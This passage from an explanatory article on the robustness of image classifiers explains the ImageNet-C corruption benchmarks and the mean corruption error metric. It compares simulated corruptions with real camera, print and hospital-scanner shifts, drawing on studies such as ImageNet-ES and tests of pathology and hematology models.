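CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same idea to two test sets of photographs 32 pixels wide, with 10 and 100 classes. Eastwood and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a small standard network, on all 19 corruptions. Averaged over the corruptions, its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 57.8% with 10 classes and from 76.4% to 36.4% with 100. With 10 classes, it recognized 91.4% of the brightened images but only 25.9% of those with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Other researchers average over only the main 15 corruptions, so their averages are not comparable with these.

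The table below sorts the corruptions by the step of image capture they imitate, because the four families do not match those steps.

| What the corruption imitates | Main corruptions | Extra corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| The scene, not the camera | Snow, frost, fog | |
| Light and exposure | Brightness, contrast | |
| Something in front of the lens | Frosted-glass blur | Spatter (rain or mud) |
| Focus and movement | Defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur | Gaussian blur |
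| Sensor noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise | Speckle noise |
| Bit errors in the data | Impulse noise | |
| Color processing | | Saturation |
| Resizing and compression | Pixelation, JPEG | |
| No usual camera fault | Elastic distortion | |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Frost can form on the lens as well as on a window, and whether fog belongs to the scene depends on the task. But replacing a camera doesn't produce frost, fog or snow, which together make up a fifth of the main corruptions.

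### Shot noise and defocus blur, step by step

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons. The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, which shows how the program does it. It scales each color value to a number *v* between 0 and 1 and multiplies this by a constant *c*, which acts as the average number of photons that a white pixel collects. It then draws a random count *n* from a Poisson distribution, the distribution that photon counts follow, and converts the count back into a color value no higher than 1:

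$$n \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(c\,v), \qquad v' = \min(1,\; n/c)$$

ImageNet-C sets *c* to 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3 at severities 1 to 5. At severity 1, a middle gray (*v* = 0.5) corresponds to 30 photons on average, with a standard deviation of √30, or about 18% of the mean. At severity 5, the average is 1.5 photons, and only four brightness levels are possible: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The gray turns black 22% of the time and white 19% of the time.

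Defocus blur imitates a lens focused at the wrong distance. Such a lens spreads each point of light into a disk, which has the shape of the aperture. The program reverses the viewpoint and replaces every pixel with the average of the pixels in a disk around it, separately for each color:

$$v'(i,j) = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{a^2+b^2\le r^2} v(i+a,\;j+b)$$

Here *r* is the radius of the disk and *N_r* is the number of pixels in it. This moving weighted average is a convolution, and the disk of weights is its kernel. The code also softens the disk's edge slightly. The radius grows from 3 pixels at severity 1 to 10 at severity 5. A disk of radius 3 holds 29 pixels, so a single white pixel on black spreads into a spot of 29 pixels, each 1/29 as bright. With a radius of 10, the spot is 21 pixels wide, almost a tenth of the width of a 224-pixel-wide image, and fine texture vanishes.

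### Mean corruption error

The same severity number can mean a mild change for one corruption and a drastic one for another. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a model *f* and a corruption *c*, they add up the error rates *E* at the five severities and divide by AlexNet's total. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions:

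$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_c \mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

In an invented example with two corruptions, AlexNet's error rates on fog are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100%, which add up to 400, and a newer model's add up to 240. On brightness, AlexNet's total is 280 and the newer model's is 140. The newer model's corruption errors are therefore 240/400 = 60% and 140/280 = 50%, and its mCE is their mean, 55%. The model gets only 38% of images wrong on average, because mCE measures its errors relative to AlexNet's. An mCE of 100% means that a model is as bad as AlexNet.

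A model can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors overall. The relative mCE corrects for this by first subtracting the error on unaltered images. If that error is 20% for the newer model and 44% for AlexNet, the ratio for fog becomes (240 − 100)/(400 − 220), or 78%, and the ratio for brightness becomes (140 − 100)/(280 − 220), or 67%. The relative mCE is then 72%, so most of the newer model's lead remains.

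The mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruptions equally, although in principle Hendrycks and Dietterich want to weight them by how often they occur in the world. Snow therefore counts as much as defocus blur, even for a camera inside a factory. The separate scores are more informative for someone about to replace a camera. For ResNet-50, the corruption error was 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur.

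### Scores since 2019

ResNet-50 made just over half as many errors as AlexNet on unaltered photographs, and its mCE was 76.7%. But its relative mCE was 105%, which means that corruptions reduced its accuracy slightly more than they reduced AlexNet's. In the three years between the two networks, classifiers had become more accurate but no more robust to degraded images. Larger networks were more robust, with ResNeXt-101 reaching an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

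Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding images repainted in artistic styles to the training set also lowered ResNet-50's mCE, to 69.3%. The leaderboard in the benchmark's code repository, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, lists 53.6% as the best ResNet-50 score.

The strongest results from 2025 come from much larger feature extractors. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an extractor trained on unlabeled images and compares it with others by freezing each one and training only a linear head on ImageNet. The ImageNet-C scores for these newer models in the table below are presumably also mean corruption errors.

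| Model | Error on unaltered images | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 |
| Franca | 15.2% | 40.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9% | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 12.7% | 24.1 |
| PE | 10.7% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6% | 19.6 |

In 2025, ImageNet-C still separated models that ordinary accuracy no longer could. SigLIP 2 and PE differ by 0.2 points on unaltered images but by 7.3 points on ImageNet-C. DINOv2 makes more errors than SigLIP 2 on unaltered images but does better on corrupted ones. The fall from 76.7 to 19.6 has several causes, since the newer models are far larger, were trained on far more images and process each photograph at a higher resolution. Large training collections may also contain many blurred and heavily compressed pictures, in which case the corruptions differ less from the training data than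 they did for ResNet-50.

General-purpose models that accept both images and text also lose accuracy on corrupted images. Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, gave several of them a list of possible classes and asked them to sort ImageNet photographs. GPT-4o classified 77.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 62.5% of those from ImageNet-C. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell further, from 62.9% to 40.8%. OpenCLIP H, a model that matches images with captions, fell from 84.4% to 67.0%. The models had to classify several images at once, which accounts for some of the errors, and o4-mini improved when the batches were smaller. All these models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

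*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) covers newer models and applies mean corruption error to questions about images, with a weak model replacing AlexNet as the reference. On the fairly easy MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B scored between 56% and 71% depending on the type of corruption. On the harder MMMU-Pro, all models scored between 85% and 102%, so the measure hardly separated them. Part of the reason is that the reference model for MMMU-Pro answers only 31.2% of the questions correctly even without corruption, so most of the errors in both the numerator and the denominator come from the difficulty of the questions. A relative score, which subtracts the errors made without corruption, would show the effect of the corruptions more clearly.

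Other evidence suggests that resistance to corruption remains a separate property. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison over seven benchmarks in which this resistance correlated only weakly with accuracy. It also cites a test of 84 CLIP models (the family that includes OpenCLIP) in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur. One possible mechanism it cites is that CLIP's features vary less, both within and between classes, as corruption becomes more severe, so the classes move closer together.

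### Handwritten characters: MNIST-C and EMNIST-DA

Researchers who develop adaptation methods often want a dataset smaller than ImageNet. For *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) corrupted the test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They began with 31 corruptions and kept 15 that degraded networks' performance in different ways, left the digits legible and could plausibly occur in the world. Seven are modified versions of ImageNet-C corruptions. Others shift, rotate or shear the digit, draw a zigzag over it, or reduce it to its outlines.

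A simple network recognized 99.2% of the unaltered digits and 90.7% of the corrupted ones. (The published average of 91.2% includes the unaltered digits.) Two corruptions caused more than half of the errors. Accuracy fell to 56.3% when the digit was shifted within the frame and to 67.2% when it was reduced to outlines. The network scored above 91% on every other corruption.

A single score on MNIST-C is weak evidence about a method, because the results depend heavily on the network. Mu and Gilmer's network recognized 91.7% of the digits in fog, while Eastwood and colleagues' network averaged 30.1% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

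Eastwood and colleagues found that nearly all adaptation methods did well on most of MNIST-C, so its shifts were too mild to tell the methods apart. They built EMNIST-DA as a harder replacement, using a larger collection of handwritten digits and letters with 47 classes, where guessing gives about 2% accuracy. They chose 13 shifts that covered a wide range of initial accuracies, including several that are simple to undo but severely reduce the accuracy of an unadapted model. Inversion, for example, swaps black and white and can be reversed exactly by subtracting every pixel value from 1, but it cut the network's accuracy from 89.4% to 5.6%. Without adaptation, accuracy averaged 29.5% over all 13 shifts.

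| Shift | Accuracy without adaptation |
|---|---|
| Shot noise | 78.5% |
| Dotted line | 76.2% |
| Zigzag | 65.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 45.1% |
| Impulse noise | 36.8% |
| Oranges | 26.5% |
| Crystals | 19.7% |
| Stripe | 15.4% |
| Inversion | 5.6% |
| Fog | 4.5% |
| Bricks | 4.2% |
| Sky | 3.8% |
| Grass | 2.3% |

A model's accuracy before adaptation poorly predicts how hard a shift is to repair. In the table, accuracy is very low for both fog and sky, but replacing the network's stored normalization averages with averages from the target images raises it to 69.0% for fog and leaves it at 3.7% for sky. Eastwood and colleagues therefore rank the shifts by accuracy after this simple repair. Without the five background shifts, accuracy before adaptation averages 40.9%.

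### What the simulation misses

ImageNet-C applies its corruptions, including noise, to photographs that a camera has already processed and compressed. In a real camera, noise enters at the sensor and then goes through every later step. Demosaicing spreads it to neighboring pixels, and noise reduction removes some of it. The simulated noise is independent at every pixel and in every color, so it looks more like raw sensor grain than like the noise in a modern phone's night photograph.

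The tone curve matters as well. The program treats a pixel's value as proportional to the number of photons, so noise grows with the square root of the value and is twice as strong in a light gray (0.8) as in a dark gray (0.2). In a real camera that applies gamma correction with an exponent of 1/2.2, the value *v* corresponds to an amount of light proportional to *v* to the power 2.2. The curve stretches differences in the dark parts and compresses them in the bright parts. If *c* is again the photon count of a white pixel, and the count is not too small, the fluctuation in the finished picture is about

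$$\frac{1}{2.2\,\sqrt{c}}\;v^{-0.1}$$

The noise is nearly the same everywhere, though slightly stronger in the dark gray than in the light gray, so the simulation puts too much of it in the bright parts of the picture.

Simulated defocus blur has a similar fault. If a lamp is a hundred times too bright for the sensor, a real lens can spread its light over 29 pixels and still leave each of them white. The program starts from an image in which the lamp is a white pixel, with the excess light already cut off, so blurring it produces a dim spot.

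A second weakness is that the benchmark applies corruptions one at a time. Real camera changes often combine several: a new exposure rule changes both noise and motion blur, and a new phone changes the lens, color processing and compression. A model might withstand each change separately but fail on the combination. Two changes might also partly cancel, as when noise reduction removes some of the noise added by a higher gain.

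The severities are also arbitrary. Even at severity 1, the mildest level, shot noise in ImageNet-C gives a white pixel only 60 photons, and the JPEG quality runs from 25 down to 7, far below what cameras normally use. Nor does a severity level have a fixed physical meaning. For images of CIFAR's size, severity 1 gives a white pixel 500 photons. Shrinking an ImageNet-C picture from 224 to 32 pixels wide would pool 49 pixels into one and give it 60 × 49 = 2,940 photons, so severity 1 represents a noisier camera in CIFAR-10-C. Mu and Gilmer say they set severities to expose the weaknesses of networks. This is sensible for comparing models, but the resulting accuracies do not predict how a model will perform on any particular device.

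The benchmark also becomes easier when training images resemble the test images. Developers routinely alter training images at random, a practice called augmentation, to make a model less sensitive to such changes. Mu and Gilmer found that training further on a single corruption raised accuracy on that corruption to about 99%. When they trained on 30 corruptions and tested on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. The gain could be large when a related corruption remained in the training set. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56.3% to 87.4%, probably because other corruptions also moved parts of the digit. Accuracy on digits crossed by an inverted stripe fell from 91.5% to 75.4%.

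The rules of ImageNet-C discourage training on its corruptions but allow training on uniform noise, which is similar to the benchmark's Gaussian noise. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that training with random noise significantly improves scores on both ImageNet-C and MNIST-C. The improvement may come partly from general robustness and partly from the similarity between the training noise and the test noise. Accuracy on MNIST-C also depended on the strength of the training noise and peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.5. If a developer picks the strength that scores best on the benchmark, the benchmark no longer tests how the model handles unfamiliar changes.

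Simulated corruptions can still help in choosing between models. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that models' results on them correlated with results on simulated blur. The correlation does not ensure that an improvement on simulated blur will be equally large on real blur, and settling that requires tests of digital augmentation on real captures.

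### Simulations closer to the physics

Several later benchmarks address these faults separately. ImageNet-3DCC, short for 3D Common Corruptions, makes corruptions depend on an estimate of how far away each part of the scene is. This matters for focus. With a simple lens focused at distance *d₀*, an object at distance *d* produces a blur disk whose width is proportional to

$$\left|\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{d_0}\right|$$

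If the lens is focused at 2 meters, a point 4 meters away is blurred into a disk half as wide as that of a point at 1 meter, and a point on the horizon is blurred as much as the one at 1 meter. ImageNet-C would blur all three equally. The effect of fog also depends on distance, but in a different way. Fog that lets through half the light from a car 50 meters away lets through only a sixteenth of the light from a car at 200 meters.

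The added realism made little difference to average scores in the one comparison that tested the same models on both benchmarks. Ramachandran and colleagues found accuracies on ImageNet-3DCC within 2.5 points of those on ImageNet-C for all eight models with results on both. GPT-4o scored 61.1% on ImageNet-3DCC and 62.5% on ImageNet-C, and the rankings differed only by two swaps between neighboring models. The averages may be close partly because of how the designers set the severities, and they could hide larger differences on individual corruptions.

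OpticsBench, from *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023), replaces the uniform disk with blur kernels derived from lens optics. Imperfections in real lenses, called aberrations, can smear a point into an asymmetric shape and affect each color differently. For a fair comparison, the benchmark matches each kernel to a disk that degrades the image about equally by several measures of optical and image quality. Networks still differed in how well they performed on the various shapes, so a good score on disk blur does not guarantee good performance with a particular lens. Training with these kernels raised performance by 6.8% on average over many corruptions, and by up to 29% at medium severities. Performance also improved on corruptions that do not use lens kernels, which suggests that what the network learned was not limited to the benchmark's own kernels.

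ImageNet-C-bar uses corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, so that training augmentations resembling the original 15 give less of an advantage. A developer can use it to check whether a gain on ImageNet-C carries over to different corruptions. The check works only as long as nobody designs augmentations with the new corruptions in mind, and the new corruptions are not necessarily closer to what a camera does.

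The most direct way to avoid altering finished pictures is to start from the raw sensor data. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022) keeps this data and models the camera's processing explicitly. Changing a setting, such as the denoising, and processing the same raw file again yields the picture that a differently configured camera would have produced from the same scene, lens and photons. Noise added to the raw values would also pass through the tone curve afterwards, as sensor noise does in a real camera.

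The processing model is differentiable, which means that one can calculate how a small change in any setting θ affects the picture *x*, and through it the classifier's error *L*:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

A developer can follow the simulator's gradient toward settings that make the classifier fail, rather than trying settings at random. The developer can also adjust the processing so that the classifier learns faster and better.

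The approach requires raw files, which ImageNet and most other collections do not have. The project therefore released two datasets of its own, one with 17,860 microscope samples and one with 10,412 drone samples. Reprocessing raw files also cannot show how a different lens or a larger sensor would affect a classifier, because either would have produced different raw values. Testing that requires a model of the new hardware or photographs taken with it.

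## Accuracy when real cameras and scanners change

The cleanest way to test a new camera is to record the same scene with the old and new cameras and compare the classifier's predictions, since only the measurement varies. These paired captures are fairly easy to make in a studio. Medical comparisons often lack this control because a new scanner tends to come with different patients and stains from a different laboratory.

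### Photographs of a screen

To build ImageNet-ES (ES stands for environment and sensor), Baek and colleagues showed 2,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 200 classes, on a large screen in a dark room and took 202,000 pictures of them. Half of the 2,000 originals form the test set. The camera took 32 pictures of each test image with the ceiling lamps on and 32 with them off. Five of each 32 used auto exposure, and the other 27 used every combination of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures. The other half of the originals, meant for tuning and training, has 64 manual settings instead of 27.

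Among the manual settings in the test set, the longest exposure lasts 250 times as long as the shortest, the widest aperture admits about ten times as much light as the narrowest, and the highest ISO amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest. Combined, these differences make the brightest setting about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, so some pictures no longer show what was on the screen.

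The table compares accuracy on the original files with accuracy on the test photographs.

| Model | Parameters | Originals | Auto exposure | Average of manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50, heavily augmented | 26 million | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 87.6% | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% |
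| EfficientNet-B3 | 12 million | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| SwinV2-T | 28 million | 90.7% | 54.2% | 63.1% |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP-b | 87 million | 94.3% | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% |
| DINOv2-b | 90 million | 93.6% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% |

With auto exposure, accuracy fell by 54 points for ResNet-50, 37 for EfficientNet-B0 and 10 for DINOv2-g, although the three were within 9 points of each other on the original images. Size alone does not explain the difference, since ResNet-152 has twelve times as many parameters as EfficientNet-B0 and did worse. The four most robust models were all trained on far more images than the others, with 2 billion captioned images for OpenCLIP and 142 million images for DINOv2.

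Photographing a screen might lower accuracy whatever the camera settings, but that effect seems small here. At the best manual setting, ResNet-50 classified 80.1% of the images correctly, so the screen and the lens can account for only about 6 of the 54 points of lost accuracy, and exposure accounts for the rest.

Oddly, auto exposure did worse for eight of the eleven models than the average of the manual settings, which includes the nearly black and nearly white pictures. Baek and colleagues attribute this to auto exposure being tuned for human viewers. A bright screen in a dark room may instead have skewed the camera's light meter reading. If so, ResNet-50's 32.2% reflects this studio more than it reflects cameras in ordinary use.

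A screen also emits its own light, so the room's lighting matters less than it would for an ordinary object. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy under auto exposure by only 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the model. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest real objects or printed photographs as more realistic subjects.

### Photographs of prints

The sequel, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses subjects that emit no light. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed each of 1,000 source images under six combinations of two lamps, again with 27 manual settings and five auto-exposure shots, for a total of 192,000 pictures.

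*Measurement Plasticity* reports that the caption-matching model CLIP ViT-B/16 correctly classified 87.6% of the original images, 49.0% of the screen photographs taken with auto exposure, and 37.7% of the print photographs. Results vary within the CLIP family, and OpenCLIP-b, a model of similar size, scored 66.3% on the screen photographs. CLIP is an older design, and these figures do not show how current multimodal models that answer questions in text would respond to a real change in exposure.

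A replication from November 2026 suggests that something other than the camera caused much of CLIP's 50-point loss of accuracy on the prints. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 of the 1,000 images again and photographed them with a different camera under five light levels. They varied only the print size and the zoom. The table gives average accuracy under auto exposure for 12 classifiers, nearly the same ones as in the table above. The picture widths are typical values for an original 500 pixels wide.

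| Version | Width of print | Width of picture after cropping | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released dataset | Not published | 280 pixels | 28.4% |
| Small print | 2.1 cm | 310 pixels | 53.9% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 2.1 cm | 840 pixels | 60.9% |
| Large print | 13 cm | 1,920 pixels | 86.3% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 13 cm | 5,180 pixels | 87.6% |

Enlarging the print raised accuracy by 32 points with the camera, lamp and exposure rule unchanged. Zooming in on the small print helped much less, which suggests that the detail was already missing from the print. For a 2.1 cm print, a 600-dpi printer has about one dot per pixel of the original, but printers usually need several dots to mix a shade.

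When a modern camera photographed the large prints on auto exposure, accuracy came close to what these classifiers achieve on digital files, which averages about 91% for the eleven models tested on ImageNet-ES. In the released dataset, even the best single manual setting averaged only 51.5% on the same 20 images, and no exposure setting can recover what was lost in printing or cropping.

The released dataset and the small prints meant to imitate it still differ by about 25 points. Yuan and colleagues found the released pictures darker and blurrier. They suggest that the original camera may have metered a large white page and so underexposed the small image on it, but they could not check this because the full protocol and the uncropped pictures are not public. The individual percentages are rough because there were only twenty images, but the gap between 28% and 88% is far too large to be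 chance.

Yuan and colleagues also photographed scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog under reflected light, front light and backlight. Under auto exposure, the 12 classifiers averaged 62.5% accuracy, even though any breed of dog counted as correct for the dog. Backlighting is hard for any camera, and with only 12 combinations of object and lighting, a single error moves a classifier's score by several points. Still, a classifier that does well on flat, evenly lit prints may do worse on solid objects.

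### What simulated corruptions can predict

Baek and colleagues tested whether training that helps on ImageNet-C also helps with real photographs. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the 1,000 ImageNet photographs in the tuning half of their dataset, using different augmentations, including AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of an image, and DeepAugment, which passes images through a network with perturbed weights. In half of the runs, they replaced half of the training images with real captures from their studio, leaving out those too distorted to recognize.

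| Fine-tuning images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, cropped and flipped | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With simple color changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With color changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half real captures | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Half real captures, with color changes | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Half real captures, with all augmentations | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on ImageNet-ES by 1.3. The loss is small and may be partly chance, but choosing a training method by its ImageNet-C score would not have improved accuracy with this camera. Real captures alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points, and every digital augmentation added to them reduced that gain. But the training captures came from the same studio, screen and camera as the test captures, so the gain might be smaller with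 a different camera.

One result seems to contradict this test. In the first table of this section, the heavily augmented ResNet-50, which was also trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, scored 21 points higher than the plain one under auto exposure. But Baek and colleagues list that network as pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuning on 1,000 images is a much weaker treatment than full training. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest a further explanation. The augmented network led the plain one by 44 points on the small prints (64.3% to 20.0%) but by only 1 point on the large ones (71.0% to 70.0%). This kind of training may help when fine detail is missing, as in the blurred and pixelated images of ImageNet-C, and do little otherwise.

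Digital changes at the time of use were no better as a substitute. *Measurement Plasticity* tested seven methods that adapt CLIP to each image using altered copies of it. When the copies also varied in hue, saturation and brightness to imitate different exposures, accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell for all seven methods, by 0.3 to 8.1 points.

Simulated corruptions do help with a more modest task, finding the images a classifier is likely to get wrong. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, ran 44 classifiers on the source images of both ES datasets and on 18 corrupted versions of each. For each classifier, they ranked the source images it got right by the average probability it gave the correct class under corruption. They then checked which of these images the classifier got wrong when a camera had photographed them from the screen or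 from a print.

Under mild conditions, the riskiest 20% of images contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. A random fifth would contain 20%. Ranking the images by the classifier's confidence on the originals, which needs no corruptions, captured 58% and 36%, so the corruptions added 9 percentage points in each case. When Wei and colleagues swapped the scores between images of the same class, the ranking became only slightly better than guessing, so most of the useful information was specific to each image.

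The method stopped working under extreme conditions, where failures were most common. Wei and colleagues measured its ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen failure ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For prints, the AUC was 0.80 under mild conditions and 0.51 under extreme ones. When a picture is nearly black, almost any image fails, however robust the original was.

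Together, these results support using simulated benchmarks to choose which images to photograph first when real tests are expensive. However, the benchmarks poorly predict how much accuracy a system will lose with a particular camera, and an improved benchmark score needs to be confirmed with real captures.

### From one hospital to four others

In medicine, the clearest example of a collapse in accuracy comes from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on patches from one hospital, where it classified 99.3% correctly. At the other four hospitals, its accuracy averaged 55.8%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

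The fall is much steeper than the one in *WILDS*, where accuracy dropped from 93.2% to 70.3% on slides from the same hospitals. This is probably mainly because the *WILDS* models trained on three hospitals instead of one. Training on a single laboratory's slides does not penalize a network for relying on the exact shade of the stain. The comparison is loose, however, because the two studies also used different networks and different test hospitals.

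Patients changed along with stains and scanners, but harder cases alone probably don't explain a fall from 99% to near chance. Eastwood and colleagues also found that replacing the network's stored normalization averages with averages from the new hospital, without using any labels, brought accuracy back to 84.0%. Such a simple change would hardly have helped if the new tumors had just been harder to recognize. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the appearance of the slides, though the effects of stain and scanner can't be separated here.

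### Blood cells from four laboratories

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested whether 15 larger feature extractors, pretrained on more varied images, would avoid such a collapse on white blood cells. Some had been pretrained on blood cells, some on tissue slides and some on everyday photographs. Sharma and Tapadiva froze each extractor and trained a linear head to distinguish five types of cell in the Acevedo dataset, recorded with a CellaVision analyzer. They then applied each classifier unchanged to three other public datasets. Matek and MLL23 were recorded with other slide scanners, and Raabin with a smartphone and a microscope.

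The reported metric is macro-F1, the F1 score computed for each cell type and then averaged, so rare types count as much as common ones. The table shows seven of the 15 extractors, along with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Acevedo.

| Extractor | Pretrained on | Acevedo (source) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | Blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-S | Blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
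| DINOv2-B | Everyday images | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Lunit-DINO | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.409 | 0.609 | 0.288 |
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| ResNet-50 | Everyday images | 0.980 | 0.357 | 0.416 | 0.304 |
| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| ResNet-18 | Nothing | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.255 | 0.096 |

All 15 models scored 0.98 or more on the source dataset. Sharma and Tapadiva report losses of 34 to 72% on the other datasets, but the losses in their individual scores cover a somewhat wider range, from 29% (RedDino on MLL23) to 75% (a small DINOv2 model on Raabin).

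The source scores were of little use in choosing an extractor. DinoBloom-L, the best on Acevedo, was also the best on Matek but came tenth on MLL23. The 15 source scores lie within 0.017 of each other, so they barely separate the extractors. Even so, a hospital that chose its model by source score would have scored 0.15 lower in macro-F1 on MLL23 than with the best model there. When Sharma and Tapadiva used each dataset in turn as the source, the best model on the source was not the best on the target in 8 of 12 pairings.

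Pretraining on the right kind of image did not settle the matter either. The two tissue extractors in the table had the same source score but differed by 0.20 on MLL23. DinoBloom's pretraining had even included images from all three target datasets, so prior exposure to a device's images does not ensure that a head trained on another device will work with them. (DinoBloom-L ranked somewhat higher with larger input images, though still behind RedDino and DinoBloom-S.)

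The errors were systematic. On MLL23, DinoBloom-B correctly identified only 16% of lymphocytes and misclassified 57% as neutrophils, while DINOv2-B correctly identified 82% of the same cells. Such errors could mislead a doctor, because a differential blood count is meant to measure the proportions of the cell types.

Not all of this can be attributed to the scanner, because the four datasets also differ in laboratory, stain, slide preparation and patients. They come from separate projects, whose experts may have distinguished similar cell types differently. Macro-F1 limits the influence of class frequencies but does not remove it, because the share of a rare type's detections that are correct still depends on how many other cells could be mistaken for it. The source scores may also be too high. Sharma and Tapadiva had to split Acevedo by image because patient identities were not consistently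 available, so cells from one patient could appear in both training and test images.

Two further experiments narrow down the cause. Simulated stain changes hardly affected DinoBloom, though it failed on MLL23, so color alone does not explain the failure and a stain simulation would not have revealed it. In the other experiment, fine-tuning a small DINOv2 model on labeled cells from Matek before training the head on Acevedo as usual raised its score from 0.497 to 0.778 on Matek and from 0.614 to 0.761 on MLL23, whose images were not used in the fine-tuning. The frozen extractors evidently did poorly partly because they lacked training on the task, which labels from any laboratory can provide.

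### Distilling a large model into a small one

Large pathology models are often too slow for routine use. A common remedy is distillation, which trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, from November 2026, measures how much of the teacher's performance on an unfamiliar scanner the student retains.

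The task is to tell dividing cells from lookalikes in breast tumors. The data contain 1,721 dividing cells and 2,714 lookalikes from 150 tumors, with 50 tumors scanned on each of three scanners. The researchers trained on two scanners and tested on the third, repeating this until they had tested on each scanner once. They chose the decision threshold using only the training scanners, as a laboratory without labels from its new scanner would have to do.

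The four teachers, with 0.3 to 1.2 billion parameters, reached F1 scores of 0.767 to 0.814 on the unseen scanner. A ResNet-18 trained on the expert labels without a teacher reached 0.711. With distillation it scored about the same, 0.704 to 0.725 depending on the teacher, and none of the differences was statistically significant. ConvNeXt-T, a somewhat larger student, improved from 0.736 to 0.765 with the best teacher, closing 37% of the gap to that teacher.

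The students learned something from their teachers, as the AUC of the ResNet-18 (here the chance that a dividing cell scores higher than a lookalike) rose from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894. However, they did not learn where the scores should lie relative to the threshold. On one scanner, a student labeled 21% of the cells as dividing when the true share was 35%. With a threshold chosen from the new scanner's labels, the F1 of the ResNet-18 with the best teacher rose from 0.725 to 0.762, and that of ConvNeXt-T from 0.765 to 0.800. A misplaced threshold thus explains roughly two fifths of the gap between teacher and student for ResNet-18 and most of it for ConvNeXt-T.

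A developer who judged the small model by its AUC alone would have missed the problem and approved it. However, these scores measure performance on an unseen scanner, not the drop from a familiar one, so some of the teachers' lead may reflect greater skill on any scanner. Each scanner also had its own 50 tumors, so the patients changed along with the device. The same is true of Aubreville's earlier comparison, in which F1 fell by more than half when the training images came from a different scanner. Dividing cells were about equally frequent across the three scanners, so their frequency is an unlikely cause here.

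### The same slide on several scanners

When a laboratory scans the same glass slide on several scanners, the patient, tissue, stain and diagnosis stay the same, so any change in a model's output comes from the scanner and its software. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used pairs of such scans from five scanners and found that the scanner alone changes the features that large pathology models extract from the same tissue. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used a multi-scanner dataset and also found a scanner bias in such models.

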